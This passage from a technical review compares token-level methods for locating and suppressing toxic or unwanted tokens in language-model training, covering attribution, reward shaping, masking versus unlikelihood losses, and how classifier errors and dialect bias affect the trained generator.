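With a threshold of 0.5, the onset is "dishwater", which also has the largest rise and the largest fall. The three methods will usually agree when the insult depends on a single word.

A left-to-right classifier can produce all the prefix scores in one pass, while leave-one-out attribution needs another pass for every deleted token. P2T, a method from Wu, Tan and colleagues' *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), avoids the extra passes by estimating how much the score would fall if a token were replaced with a blank one instead of deleted. It uses the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in each token's embedding (the list of numbers that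 represents it). Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the blank's gives the estimate for every token at once. The estimate is rough because replacing a whole token isn't a small change.

### Where the three methods disagree

Some insults depend on a word that comes well before the end. Suppose "You have a face only a mother could" scores 0.08, and adding "love" raises the score to 0.80. "Love" is then both the onset and the token with the largest rise, 0.72. But deleting "only" leaves "You have a face a mother could love", which might score 0.03, a fall of 0.77. Leave-one-out attribution therefore selects "only", which is the better choice because hardly any other ending fits once the generator has written "only a mother could", and "love" is the friendliest word in the sentence. A classifier that forecasts the ending would probably raise its score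 earlier, at "only" or "mother".

Negation causes a different problem because later words can reverse nearly all of an early rise in the score. "Stupid is not a word I would use for you" might score 0.60 after the first word, 0.20 after "not" and 0.05 at the end. The onset method flags "Stupid", where the score rises by 0.58, even though the sentence is kind. Leave-one-out attribution on the whole sentence finds no offending token, and deleting "not" would raise the score a lot.

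Two words can also be insulting only in combination. In "Your aunt is an old bat", deleting either "old" or "bat" removes most of the insult, so both have a large fall. The onset and the rise identify only "bat", which is more useful for training because "Your aunt is an old" could still have ended with "friend". When a text contains two separate insults, as in "You lazy, useless man", leave-one-out attribution misses both. Deleting either word leaves the other insult in place, so neither has a large fall.

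No single method works best in all these cases. Training also needs a position where the generator could have written something better, which is slightly different from the cause of the insult.

### Turning the rise into a reward

TOLE, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's score. The idea comes from the form of Bayes' rule that NADO also uses, which depends on the ratio of the score after a token to the score before it. TOLE uses the difference instead, which isn't equivalent. A token that raises the chance of positive text from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles it, but gets the same reward as one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92.

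TOLE sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise within each band to guard against small classifier errors. This does not correct an error large enough to put a token in the wrong band.

Li and colleagues tested both parts of this procedure. With the raw rewards, the generator controlled sentiment less accurately and its text became less varied. Noise slowed training at first but led to better control. When they added noise without bands, the results depended heavily on how strong the noise was. The number of bands made little difference to the final result, though training was slightly faster with five or seven than with three or nine.

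Each token's update in TOLE uses only that token's own reward. The method would therefore discourage "Stupid" in the example above, despite the "not" two words later. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take the same differences from an ordinary reward model but use them in reinforcement learning algorithms that also credit a token with later rewards. If those later rewards count in full, nearly everything cancels, and the total from a token onward is

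final score - score just before the token

For "Stupid" this is 0.05 - 0.02, or 0.03, so the word gets almost no blame.

A single reward at the end would instead credit every token with the final score. The two totals differ only by the score before the token, which doesn't depend on the token the generator chooses next. The RED paper shows that the best possible generator is therefore the same under both kinds of reward. Rewards of this kind can make learning faster and steadier, but in theory they don't change its goal. (Practical algorithms often discount distant rewards, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

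### FORGE: find the token, test alternatives, then edit

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, combine the onset with leave-one-out attribution, and then check which other words the generator could have used:

1. The generator continues a prompt, always choosing the most probable token. A toxicity classifier scores every prefix, and the first score above 0.1 marks the onset.
2. FORGE deletes each of the five tokens up to and including the onset in turn. The token whose deletion lowers the score most marks the position to repair.
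3. FORGE tries the generator's 30 most probable tokens at that position and scores the resulting texts. The most probable acceptable token becomes the replacement, and the most probable toxic ones become the tokens to push down.
4. An editing method changes the generator's weights to favor the replacement.
5. The generator writes the continuation again. FORGE undoes the edit if the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02. Otherwise it keeps the edit and looks for the next onset.

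In "You have a face only a mother could love", the onset is "love" and the five-token window starts at "only", so FORGE would look for alternatives to "only". Adding "very patient" before "mother" would put "only" outside the window.

Hsu and colleagues tried two editing methods. The first looks for a small change to the output layer, which computes the logits. The change must put the replacement's logit at least 0.1 above those of the toxic tokens, and must preserve the generator's first choices on neutral prompts and at positions the method has already repaired. For a given prefix, the logits are weighted sums of fixed numbers, so a solver can meet these conditions exactly. The second method edits layers in the middle of the network and restricts the changes to directions that neutral text hardly uses.

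The guarantee for the output layer covers only the prompts used for repair. On those prompts, a logit lead of 0.1 for the replacement token is enough to prevent the toxic token from being chosen if the generator always picks the most probable token. If it samples instead, the toxic token could still be 90% as likely as its replacement, because e^-0.1 is about 0.90.

The edits carried over to new prompts. Hsu and colleagues repaired five models with up to 3 billion parameters, using a few dozen prompts about gender, and tested them on 1,886 others. Average toxicity fell by 70.5% to 93.7%, and perplexity rose by 0.1% to 20.4%. For GPT-2, only nine of the 42 repair prompts needed repair, and 16 small edits to the output layer were enough.

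| GPT-2 version | Average toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.139 | – |
| FORGE, output layer | 0.040 | 7.4% |
| FORGE, middle layers | 0.012 | 3.1% |
| Unlikelihood, small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.045 | 26.5% |
| Unlikelihood, all weights | 0.028 | 407.2% |

FORGE's lead over the two unlikelihood versions may not come from finding the right token. Those versions penalize whole toxic continuations, but they also differ from FORGE in changing the weights by ordinary gradient training and never undoing a bad update. Hsu and colleagues don't report a version of FORGE that keeps its editing method but applies it to a random token or to every token.

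Some of the increase in perplexity also came from training for too long. When Hsu and colleagues stopped full training early, perplexity rose by only 22.9%. Differences in toxicity between demographic groups still shrank by 82.6%, compared with 72.3% for FORGE's output-layer edits and 94.1% for its middle-layer edits.

### SafeLLM: trace the token inside the generator

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also chooses a token to suppress, but looks for it partly inside the generator. It first checks whether a reply is harmful by averaging an external classifier's score with the generator's own judgment. If the average is above a threshold, it traces the harmful token.

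The paper describes using leave-one-out attribution to find the offending token, but its algorithm uses a different measure. It calculates how strongly the generator's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, favor each token in the reply. A weakness of this measure is that those layers can also strongly favor a harmless word, such as "like" after "tastes". The algorithm then multiplies this number by the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest product. Because a log-probability is never positive, this rule, taken literally, wouldn't pick the token that the layers favor most.

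To suppress the token, SafeLLM switches off the feed-forward part of each layer in turn to find the layer where this lowers the token's probability most. It then changes that layer's weights so that the same internal pattern no longer leads to the token. It also limits how much the layer's output may change for harmless inputs, which protects the generator's other abilities.

SafeLLM reduced the share of unwanted replies from the chatbot Vicuna-7B from 79.7% to 6.2% on one set of test prompts designed to get around safety training. DPO reduced it to 21.9%, and three other methods for removing harmful knowledge reduced it to between 6.5% and 8.7%. In Li and colleagues' table, the rate for Llama-2 was 7.9% with SafeLLM and 6.9% with Safe Unlearning, which trains against harmful replies without tracing individual tokens. This contradicts their claim that SafeLLM had the lowest rate for every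 model and test.

SafeLLM barely changed the models' scores on question-answering tests. Vicuna stayed at 34.7 on OpenBookQA, a science test, and went from 36.3 to 36.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The other three methods also kept these scores within half a point. Open-ended replies are a harder test. Llama-2's win rates for these fell from 93.6% to 89.1% on one benchmark and from 87.5% to 82.7% on another. Allowing larger changes to Vicuna's weights cut unwanted replies on the training prompts to 1.3%, but also lowered its win rate from 66.6% to 45.8%.

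The suppression also seems to affect much more than the traced tokens. Vicuna's perplexity on harmful text from the same test set rose from 16.7 to about 22 million. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of a harmful word fell to 6 in a billion. If one token in twenty had become that improbable and the others had not changed, perplexity would have risen only to about 37. The edits must have made nearly all the tokens in these texts, including harmless ones, extremely improbable.

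### Does finer blame beat a label on the whole reply?

Neither the FORGE nor the SafeLLM evaluation isolates the effect of how blame is spread over a text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this more cleanly, for toxicity, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained two versions of GPT-2 Large with PPO, using rewards from Perspective API. One version received a single reward based on the score of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ mainly in when the model receives feedback.

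Toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.192 for the original model. These figures take the highest score among four continuations, averaged over prompts and three runs. Perplexity was 9.77, 11.75 and 9.58, respectively. Perspective API also graded the results, but it did so for both versions. This is good evidence that finer feedback helps reduce toxicity, although a sentence is still much longer than a token.

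There is less token-level evidence on controlling attributes. A version of TOLE with one reward per sentence, and the same bands and noise, learned sentiment control much more slowly than the token-level version. Li and colleagues show only a training curve for the sentence version, without final scores, so the result mainly supports a gain in speed. On question answering with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the RED paper reports higher reward scores and better GPT-4 ratings for its token-level rewards than for a single final reward. It also reports that an older method, which assigns blame according to the reward model's attention weights, did worse than ordinary PPO with one reward at the end, so blaming the wrong tokens can be worse than spreading the blame evenly.

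P2T provides the clearest test with individual tokens, but only for math. Its scorer rates each step of a solution, and every token in the step receives

step reward × (1 + 0.5 × the token's share of the total influence)

A token's influence is the absolute value of the estimated fall. In a step with a reward of -1, a token with 60% of the influence gets -1.30 and one with 10% gets -1.05, so most of the penalty is the same for every token.

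Wu and colleagues measured the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter math model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.0% with a reward only for the final answer, 50.6% after adding the same reward to every token of a step, and 53.8% when the rewards varied within steps. The last gain, 3.2 points, comes only from varying the rewards within steps. It is surprisingly large, since the term that varies them changes the average token's reward by just 1% in a 50-token step.

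The gain also depended on details of the method. Using the end-of-reply marker as the blank token lowered accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below the version with equal rewards within each step. The researchers think this marker not only removes a word but also affects the scorer's judgment. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, when tokens that raised the score were treated differently from those that lowered it. With the weakest of three scorers, accuracy was 50.0%.

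These experiments are fairly good evidence that assigning blame more finely helps reinforcement learning when the scorer is reliable. They are weaker evidence about CRINGE and unlikelihood training, because none of them applies such a loss to tokens picked out by a classifier. The closest comparison is the translation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where human error marks clearly beat whole-translation labels for only one of the two language pairs. A classifier's marks would probably be less accurate, so the benefit could well be smaller.

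## Should a flagged token be pushed down or only left out of training?

Once a classifier has flagged a token, a developer can train the generator to push its probability down, or can mask it, which only stops training the generator to write it. A masked token stays in the text, and the generator reads it when predicting later tokens, but the loss skips it. If a training text reads "You are a complete idiot, he wrote, and he apologized the next day", masking "idiot" means the generator isn't trained to write that word there. The generator still learns from the rest of the sentence what tends to follow an insult.

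The difference between the two options depends on how likely the generator already is to write the token. The table shows the push on the token's logit, where a positive number makes the token more likely.

| Probability of the flagged token | Imitation | Masking | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.99 | 0 | -0.01 |
| 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 | -0.60 |

When the generator gives a flagged token a probability of 0.01, nearly all the benefit comes from no longer training it to imitate the token, and pushing the token down adds almost nothing. When the probability is 0.60, pushing it down makes the larger difference. So masking, which only leaves the token out of training, should suit a generator that hasn't yet learned a fault, and pushing down should suit one that has.

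Masking a flagged token can still make it less likely, because the generator learns from the unflagged alternatives. Suppose "You are a complete" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "idiot" 60 times, "stranger" 30 times and "mystery" 10 times. The classifier flags 57, 3 and 1 of these, which leaves 3, 27 and 9. The loss on the remaining 39 tokens is lowest at probabilities of 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23, the same values that Bayes' rule gave for guided decoding. Adding the unlikelihood loss on the 61 flagged tokens would lower the probability of "idiot" further, to about 0.03. But masking has this effect only where the training text contains unflagged alternatives after similar prefixes.

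### An early comparison with mixed results

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared unlikelihood training with filtering, using the same scores for both. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. For toxicity, a classifier scored every sentence. For filtering, they removed the documents with the worst average scores. For unlikelihood training, they kept all the documents but applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the badly scored sentences. They repeated the experiment with personal information and with Python code that breaks a style guide.

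Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity, and the resulting model was by far the most resistant to prompts designed to elicit toxic text. But after further training on eight language-understanding tasks, it averaged 68.8, compared with 71.0 for filtering and 72.1 for ordinary training. For personal information, unlikelihood training reduced leaks only slightly, but its task average was 72.9, compared with 71.4 for filtering.

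The threshold, which the paper lists as 0.00078, may have caused some of the damage in the toxicity experiment. If that number is a probability of toxicity, the loss penalized many sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless.

The comparison also varies two things at once, because filtering dropped whole documents while unlikelihood training penalized sentences. Later experiments come closer to testing the amount of text separately from the method applied to it.

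### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared masking and unlikelihood in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They call their approach SLUNG. They continued training OLMo 1B, an open language model, from a point shortly before the end of its original training, for about 4 billion more tokens. They mixed into this text 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's training data. A classifier scored each sentence, and they gave every token its sentence's score.

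| Toxicity score | Reddit tokens | Masked version | Unlikelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 97 million | Imitate | Imitate |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 million | Mask | Imitate |
| Above 0.99 | 34 million | Mask | Push down |

The two versions treat the middle group differently because pushing down those tokens slightly harmed the model. Wang and colleagues attribute this harm to false alarms, which affect unlikelihood more than masking. Because of this difference, the experiment doesn't compare the two losses on the same tokens.

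To measure generation, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective API. To measure understanding, they trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal representations. Ordinary training on the Reddit text made the model's own writing much more toxic. Both SLUNG versions avoided most of that increase, and their representations were better for recognizing toxicity than those of the ordinarily trained model. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the toxic ones seem to have taught the model something even though it never learned to imitate them. (The paper plots these results without listing the figures.)

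The masked version predicted harmless Reddit text better, with a perplexity of 17.14 compared with 17.91 for the unlikelihood version. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences scored 17.19. On OLMo's usual training text, all the versions scored 10.82 or 10.83. Pushing down fewer than 1% of the training tokens therefore made the generator somewhat worse at harmless text in the same style. In shorter runs with up to 320 million toxic tokens, masking also made better use of the additional data.

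Part of this harm probably comes from penalizing every token in a flagged sentence. For marked translation errors, Zhang and colleagues use a gentler loss, which applies the unlikelihood loss to the probability of the whole marked stretch, the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a stretch has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its probability is 0.09. The push is then about 0.01 on the first token and 0.09 on the second, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 if each token had its own unlikelihood loss. The generator can make the stretch unlikely by changing mainly the less predictable token. This loss might also reduce the damage in toxic sentences, but SLUNG used the ordinary per-token loss.

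### The same tokens, masked or pushed down

Wang and colleagues' second experiment is a cleaner comparison. They trained OLMo 1B on answers to questions about invented authors, to teach it the facts but not the names. Every name was flagged, so both versions acted on the same tokens and classifier mistakes couldn't affect the comparison. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct.

| Method | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
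|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Pushing the names down removed more than half of the few that masking had left. It did not clearly reduce correctness here, since the differences are within the variation between runs. Both versions learned fewer facts than the model trained the ordinary way.

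Masking worked surprisingly well given the untrained model's strong tendency to copy names from the questions. This was probably because the answers contained many unflagged alternatives. The trained models often began with "She" or "He" where they would otherwise have written a name.

### Keeping knowledge out from the beginning

A developer may want to keep a whole subject out of a model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried to prevent models from learning it while preserving related knowledge, such as biology.

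They needed labels for individual tokens, which they produced without human annotators:

1. They ran text through Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activations into features. Other language models described these features and picked out the medical ones, which left about 600.
2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. Its neighbors joined it if they activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count.
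3. They trained a much cheaper classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens, half of them medical. It uses the representations of two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left.

The final classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for one built on a larger general-purpose network. It reads in both directions, so it can use later words to tell whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. This means it isn't a prefix classifier, but it doesn't need to be, because masking acts only on text that already exists.

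In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens made medical text as hard to predict as filtering documents did, with less damage to predictions about biology. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a good deal of medical text was in documents that the classifier kept.

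The gap grew with model size. The largest model (1.8 billion parameters), trained with medical tokens filtered out, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two medical exams.

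The figure of one seven-thousandth comes from a stricter version called removal, which masks each medical token and also replaces it with a placeholder, so the model can't read it. Removal was harder to undo than masking alone. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the one trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as the masked one to catch up with an unfiltered model. The masked model had apparently learned something about medicine from reading medical words as context. This kind of learning is useful when a model has to recognize toxic comments, but it is a weakness when the knowledge itself is dangerous.

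Removal didn't make it harder to teach the model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while the masked model refused slightly less often. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with removal only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They don't expect this to work for toxicity, because toxic sentences use words that also appear in harmless ones.

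Masking was about ten times less effective when the researchers started it only after 40% of training. This fits the idea that masking keeps a model from learning something but does little to remove what it has already learned.

### What noisy labels cost

To see how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random and trained new models. A small number of added errors made the filter much less effective, and further errors made less difference. The labels contained errors even before any were flipped, since their best classifier disagreed with the original token labels 11% of the time.

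A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and filtering much more text. This removes nearly all the medical content and some of the other text, and large models can still learn the other subjects from what remains. However, the model performs worse on everything, and making up for that takes more computation.

Crude labels did much less harm when used to train the classifiers themselves. Giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document made the classifier only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. Token classifiers trained on labels from a much weaker classifier also performed better than that classifier, while document classifiers trained this way performed worse than it.

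However, random flips are only a rough model of real mistakes. A classifier that never recognizes one drug's name leaves everything about that drug in the training text, whereas a classifier that makes random errors still removes at least part of it.

### Two reference models choose the mask

Fine-tuning differs because the generator has already learned both to answer and to refuse. Even a few harmful examples in a company's own data can weaken a chatbot's refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, found that the biggest changes occur in the first few tokens of a reply, where agreement replaces "I cannot". Masking the first five tokens of every reply made the model safer but worse at its task, since those tokens also carry useful information.

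Their method, TOSS, decides token by token. It fine-tunes two copies of the original chatbot, one on harmful replies to harmful requests and one on good examples of the task. Each token in the company's data then gets the score

log P_harmful(token) - log P_task(token)

If the harmful copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 and the task copy gives it 0.1, the score is log(4), or 1.39. A word with the same probability under both copies scores zero. TOSS masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in the whole dataset, so it can mask many tokens in a harmful reply and none in a harmless one. Masking 10% of every reply instead was much less safe.

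Li and colleagues tested this on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a baseline fine-tuned on all the examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's replies to the baseline's, so 50% means no improvement. SEAL and DSIR are earlier methods that discard whole examples. TOSS-Pro retrains the harmful copy twice, each time adding the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

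| Method | Safety, Anthropic test | Safety, HEx-PHI | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens masked | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| DSIR | 67.4% | 60.8% | 53.8% |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS leads by a wide margin, but masking random tokens also won 65% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, so smaller differences on that test mean little. The Anthropic test may also overstate TOSS's advantage, because the harmful copy's training data, the harmful examples in the dataset and the test requests all came from Anthropic's published safety data. The text TOSS had to find was therefore much like the text it had learned from. Win rates measure how often GPT-4o preferred a model's replies, so they don't show how often those replies were harmful.

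SEAL and DSIR also score examples differently from TOSS, so the table alone doesn't show that masking tokens is better than discarding examples. Better evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues averaged the TOSS scores over each example and discarded the worst examples. The results were substantially worse than with token masks. Li and colleagues did not test pushing the flagged tokens down.

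### Which choice suits which aim?

For a developer training a new model, the evidence favors leaving flagged tokens out from the start. Removing them is better if the model shouldn't have the knowledge at all, and masking them is better if it has to understand the text without writing it. Neither TOSS nor Rathi and Radford's experiments tested pushing tokens down, so they show that selective training works but not that it works better than unlikelihood training.

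The case for pushing flagged tokens down is stronger when the generator already has the fault. In the experiment with authors' names, pushing down left fewer unwanted tokens than masking did, with no clear downside. Masking also does little against repetition, because human text contains almost no repetition to mask.

When the flags are doubtful, masking is the safer default, because wrongly masking a token only loses one training target, while wrongly penalizing it makes the model less likely to produce it. One compromise would be to push down only the tokens with very high scores and mask the uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues' unlikelihood version was similar, but it trained the model to imitate the uncertain sentences instead of masking them.

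These experiments don't include the most important comparison for prefix classifiers. That would mean flagging individual tokens with one classifier, then training two otherwise identical generators, one with those tokens masked and the other with them pushed down. The names experiment made this comparison, but with perfect labels and a 1-billion-parameter model. For toxicity and contradiction, where labels are never perfect, there is only indirect evidence about which method is better.

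## How do the classifier's errors pass into the trained model?

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the tokens it flags, because unwanted tokens are rare. Suppose one token in 100 is unwanted, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 tokens, it flags 90 of the 100 unwanted ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

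This share depends heavily on the threshold. The second row of the table repeats the example, and the other rows use invented error rates for lower and higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Unwanted tokens caught | Harmless tokens flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 97 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
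| High | 70% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

False alarms affect the share of flags that are correct much more than misses do. If the medium classifier caught every unwanted token, 17% of its flags would be correct, compared with 48% if it instead flagged only 1% of the harmless tokens.

Counting wrong flags can understate how much the classifier's errors affect the trained model. The unlikelihood loss pushes each flagged token down in proportion to its probability, and harmless words are often more predictable than unwanted ones. If the wrongly flagged tokens have an average probability of 0.5 and the unwanted ones 0.1, harmless tokens receive 96% of the total push. Training on ordinary text counteracts this for common words such as "the", but not for harmless words that rarely appear in it.

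### What one false alarm does

Suppose a generator continues "After the wedding, Anna kissed her" with "wife" at probability 0.6, "husband" at 0.3 and "mother" at 0.1, and a classifier wrongly flags "wife".

The unlikelihood loss lowers the logit of "wife" by 0.6 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.45 for "husband" and 0.15 for "mother". If one update moved the logits by these amounts, the probabilities would become 0.36 for "wife", 0.51 for "husband" and 0.13 for "mother". "Husband" would gain 89% of the probability that "wife" loses, although it previously held only 75% of the probability outside "wife". The mistake therefore makes "wife" rarer and the most common alternative more dominant.

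CRINGE raises only the logit of the alternative it has sampled. If that is "mother", the loss pushes the logit of "wife" down and that of "mother" up, each with a slope of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86. The same kind of update would give "wife" a probability of 0.32, "husband" 0.38 and "mother" 0.30. One false alarm would triple the probability of a word that the generator had given a low probability.

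| Probability of the flagged token | Probability of the alternative | Push, unlikelihood | Push, CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

When the classifier flags a harmless token, both losses push it down hardest if the generator was confident about it. The false alarm also removes the upward push of 1 - p that the imitation loss would have given a token of probability p in the acceptable text. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses an upward push of 0.99 and gains a downward push of 0.01, while a token with a probability of 0.60 loses 0.40 and gains 0.60. The total difference is 1 in both cases, so a false alarm harms a rare word just as much, mostly through the loss of a positive example.

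In DisCup, the weights for pushing candidates down add up to one, so a harmless word that wrongly gets a very low score can also take weight away from a real insult. Suppose the classifier scores an insult 0.2 for being harmless and scores a harmless word 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01, which Zhang and Song used for toxicity, the harmless word gets about 22,000 times the weight of the insult. The likelihood term still lowers the insult's probability, but the unlikelihood term barely penalizes the insult.

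Scoring unfinished text adds another source of false alarms, because a token may be only the first part of a word. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, observed that cutting off a text after a fixed number of tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end, which can wrongly trigger a toxicity classifier. The full word might have been "assistant". Such fragments occur constantly when a classifier scores every prefix, and the classifier will misjudge them unless it was trained on them.

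### A missed insult becomes an example to imitate

In guided decoding, if the classifier fails to flag a token it should have, the generator's probabilities stay roughly the same. Training can make that token more likely, because most methods train the model to imitate text that the classifier hasn't flagged.

Suppose that 100 training comments begin with "You are a complete", and 60 continue with "idiot" and 40 with harmless words. The classifier flags 54 of the insults and misses six. If p is the probability the model assigns to "idiot" after this opening, the six missed insults push the word's logit up with a total slope of 6(1 - p). The 40 harmless comments push it down by 40p, and the unlikelihood loss on the 54 flagged insults pushes it down by another 54p. The upward and downward slopes balance at p = 0.06. If the developer masks the flagged insults instead, the 54p term disappears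 and the slopes balance at p = 6/46, or about 0.13.

Longer training on the same labels won't remove the remaining insults. Giving the unlikelihood loss a larger weight would reduce them, but it would also strengthen the effect of every false alarm. A higher threshold leaves more insults. If the classifier then flags only 24 of the 60, the probability of "idiot" settles at 0.36 with the unlikelihood loss and 0.47 with masking.

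DisCup can train a model to use an insult that appears nowhere in the training text. The generator supplies the candidate tokens, which may include an insult, and if the classifier mistakenly gives that insult one of the best scores, the likelihood term makes it more probable.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Two classifiers with the same error rate can have very different effects. Suppose "My new neighbors are" occurs 100 times in harmless text, followed by "friendly" 90 times and "Muslim" 10 times, and a classifier wrongly flags five of these continuations.

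Suppose "friendly" appears 90 times and "Muslim" 10 times, and the classifier wrongly flags five of these words. If the mistakes are random, about 4.5 of them will fall on "friendly" and 0.5 on "Muslim". Masking the flagged words then leaves 85.5 uses of "friendly" and 9.5 of "Muslim", so "Muslim" keeps its 10% share. If the classifier associates "Muslim" with abuse, all five mistakes may fall on that word. Masking then leaves 90 uses of "friendly" and 5 of "Muslim", and the share of "Muslim" drops to 5.3%.

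The unlikelihood loss gives a similar result for systematic mistakes, with "Muslim" settling at 5%. Random mistakes don't fully average out under this loss, because they push the common word down more often, which raises the probability of the alternative. If these two words were the only options, random mistakes would leave "Muslim" at 14%. Random false alarms therefore make the generator's probabilities more even than those of the text it learned from.

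Random errors can do harm in other ways too. Rathi and Radford found that a few flipped labels greatly weakened their token filter. But systematic errors are a bigger problem because they recur in every similar context. With more training text, random errors average out, while the generator learns the systematic ones more thoroughly. Both classifiers in the example make five mistakes in 100, so their overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error each one makes.

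### What detoxification did to text by and about minority groups

The best-documented systematic errors concern dialect and the names of social groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace them to two biases in the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text labeled toxic.

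*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence for the first bias. One study of widely used hate-speech datasets found that the resulting classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Another study trained classifiers on five tweet datasets and found racial bias in every classifier, so one bad dataset can't explain the pattern.

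Xu and colleagues tested whether such errors reach the generator. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: fine-tuning it on nontoxic comments, guiding it with GeDi, guiding it with PPLM, and generating ten texts and keeping the least toxic. They then measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream English (which they call White-Aligned English) and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

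Stronger control widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Before detoxification, perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times as high as on their mainstream equivalents. At the strongest GeDi setting in that test, it was nearly 400 times as high. A generator that far from its original probabilities is probably of little use for any dialect, so the fact that the gap grew is more informative than how much it grew.

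Human raters saw the same pattern in the generated text. They compared the detoxified systems' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified systems produced less fluent and less relevant text after prompts in African American English than after prompts in mainstream English. The detoxification data consisted of comments rather than tweets, which could explain some of the overall decline but doesn't easily explain the difference between dialects.

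Welbl and colleagues provide better evidence about training, because only one of the other study's four methods changed the generator. They removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold from a set of web text, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a nontoxic prompt was toxic, and the average loss per token on Wikipedia text.

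| Documents removed | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.87 |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.93 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.97 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 3.14 |

The first cut removed 15% of the documents and lowered the toxicity rate by 16 points. The last cut removed more than half of the remaining documents but lowered the rate by only three points. It also caused most of the increase in loss, because a document with a score just above 0.05 is almost certainly harmless.

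Filtering also increased the models' loss more on some kinds of text than on others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering increased the loss more for text about the actresses. The increase was also larger for tweets in African American English than for mainstream tweets, and larger for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. It was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which an existing weakness of the model can't explain, because the unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about any other ethnic group.

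The experiment shows that a classifier's false alarms can affect what a generator learns when flagged documents are removed from its training data. It doesn't measure how much worse the effect would be with an unlikelihood or CRINGE loss, which would train the model to lower the probability of flagged tokens.

### Does the problem persist in newer systems?

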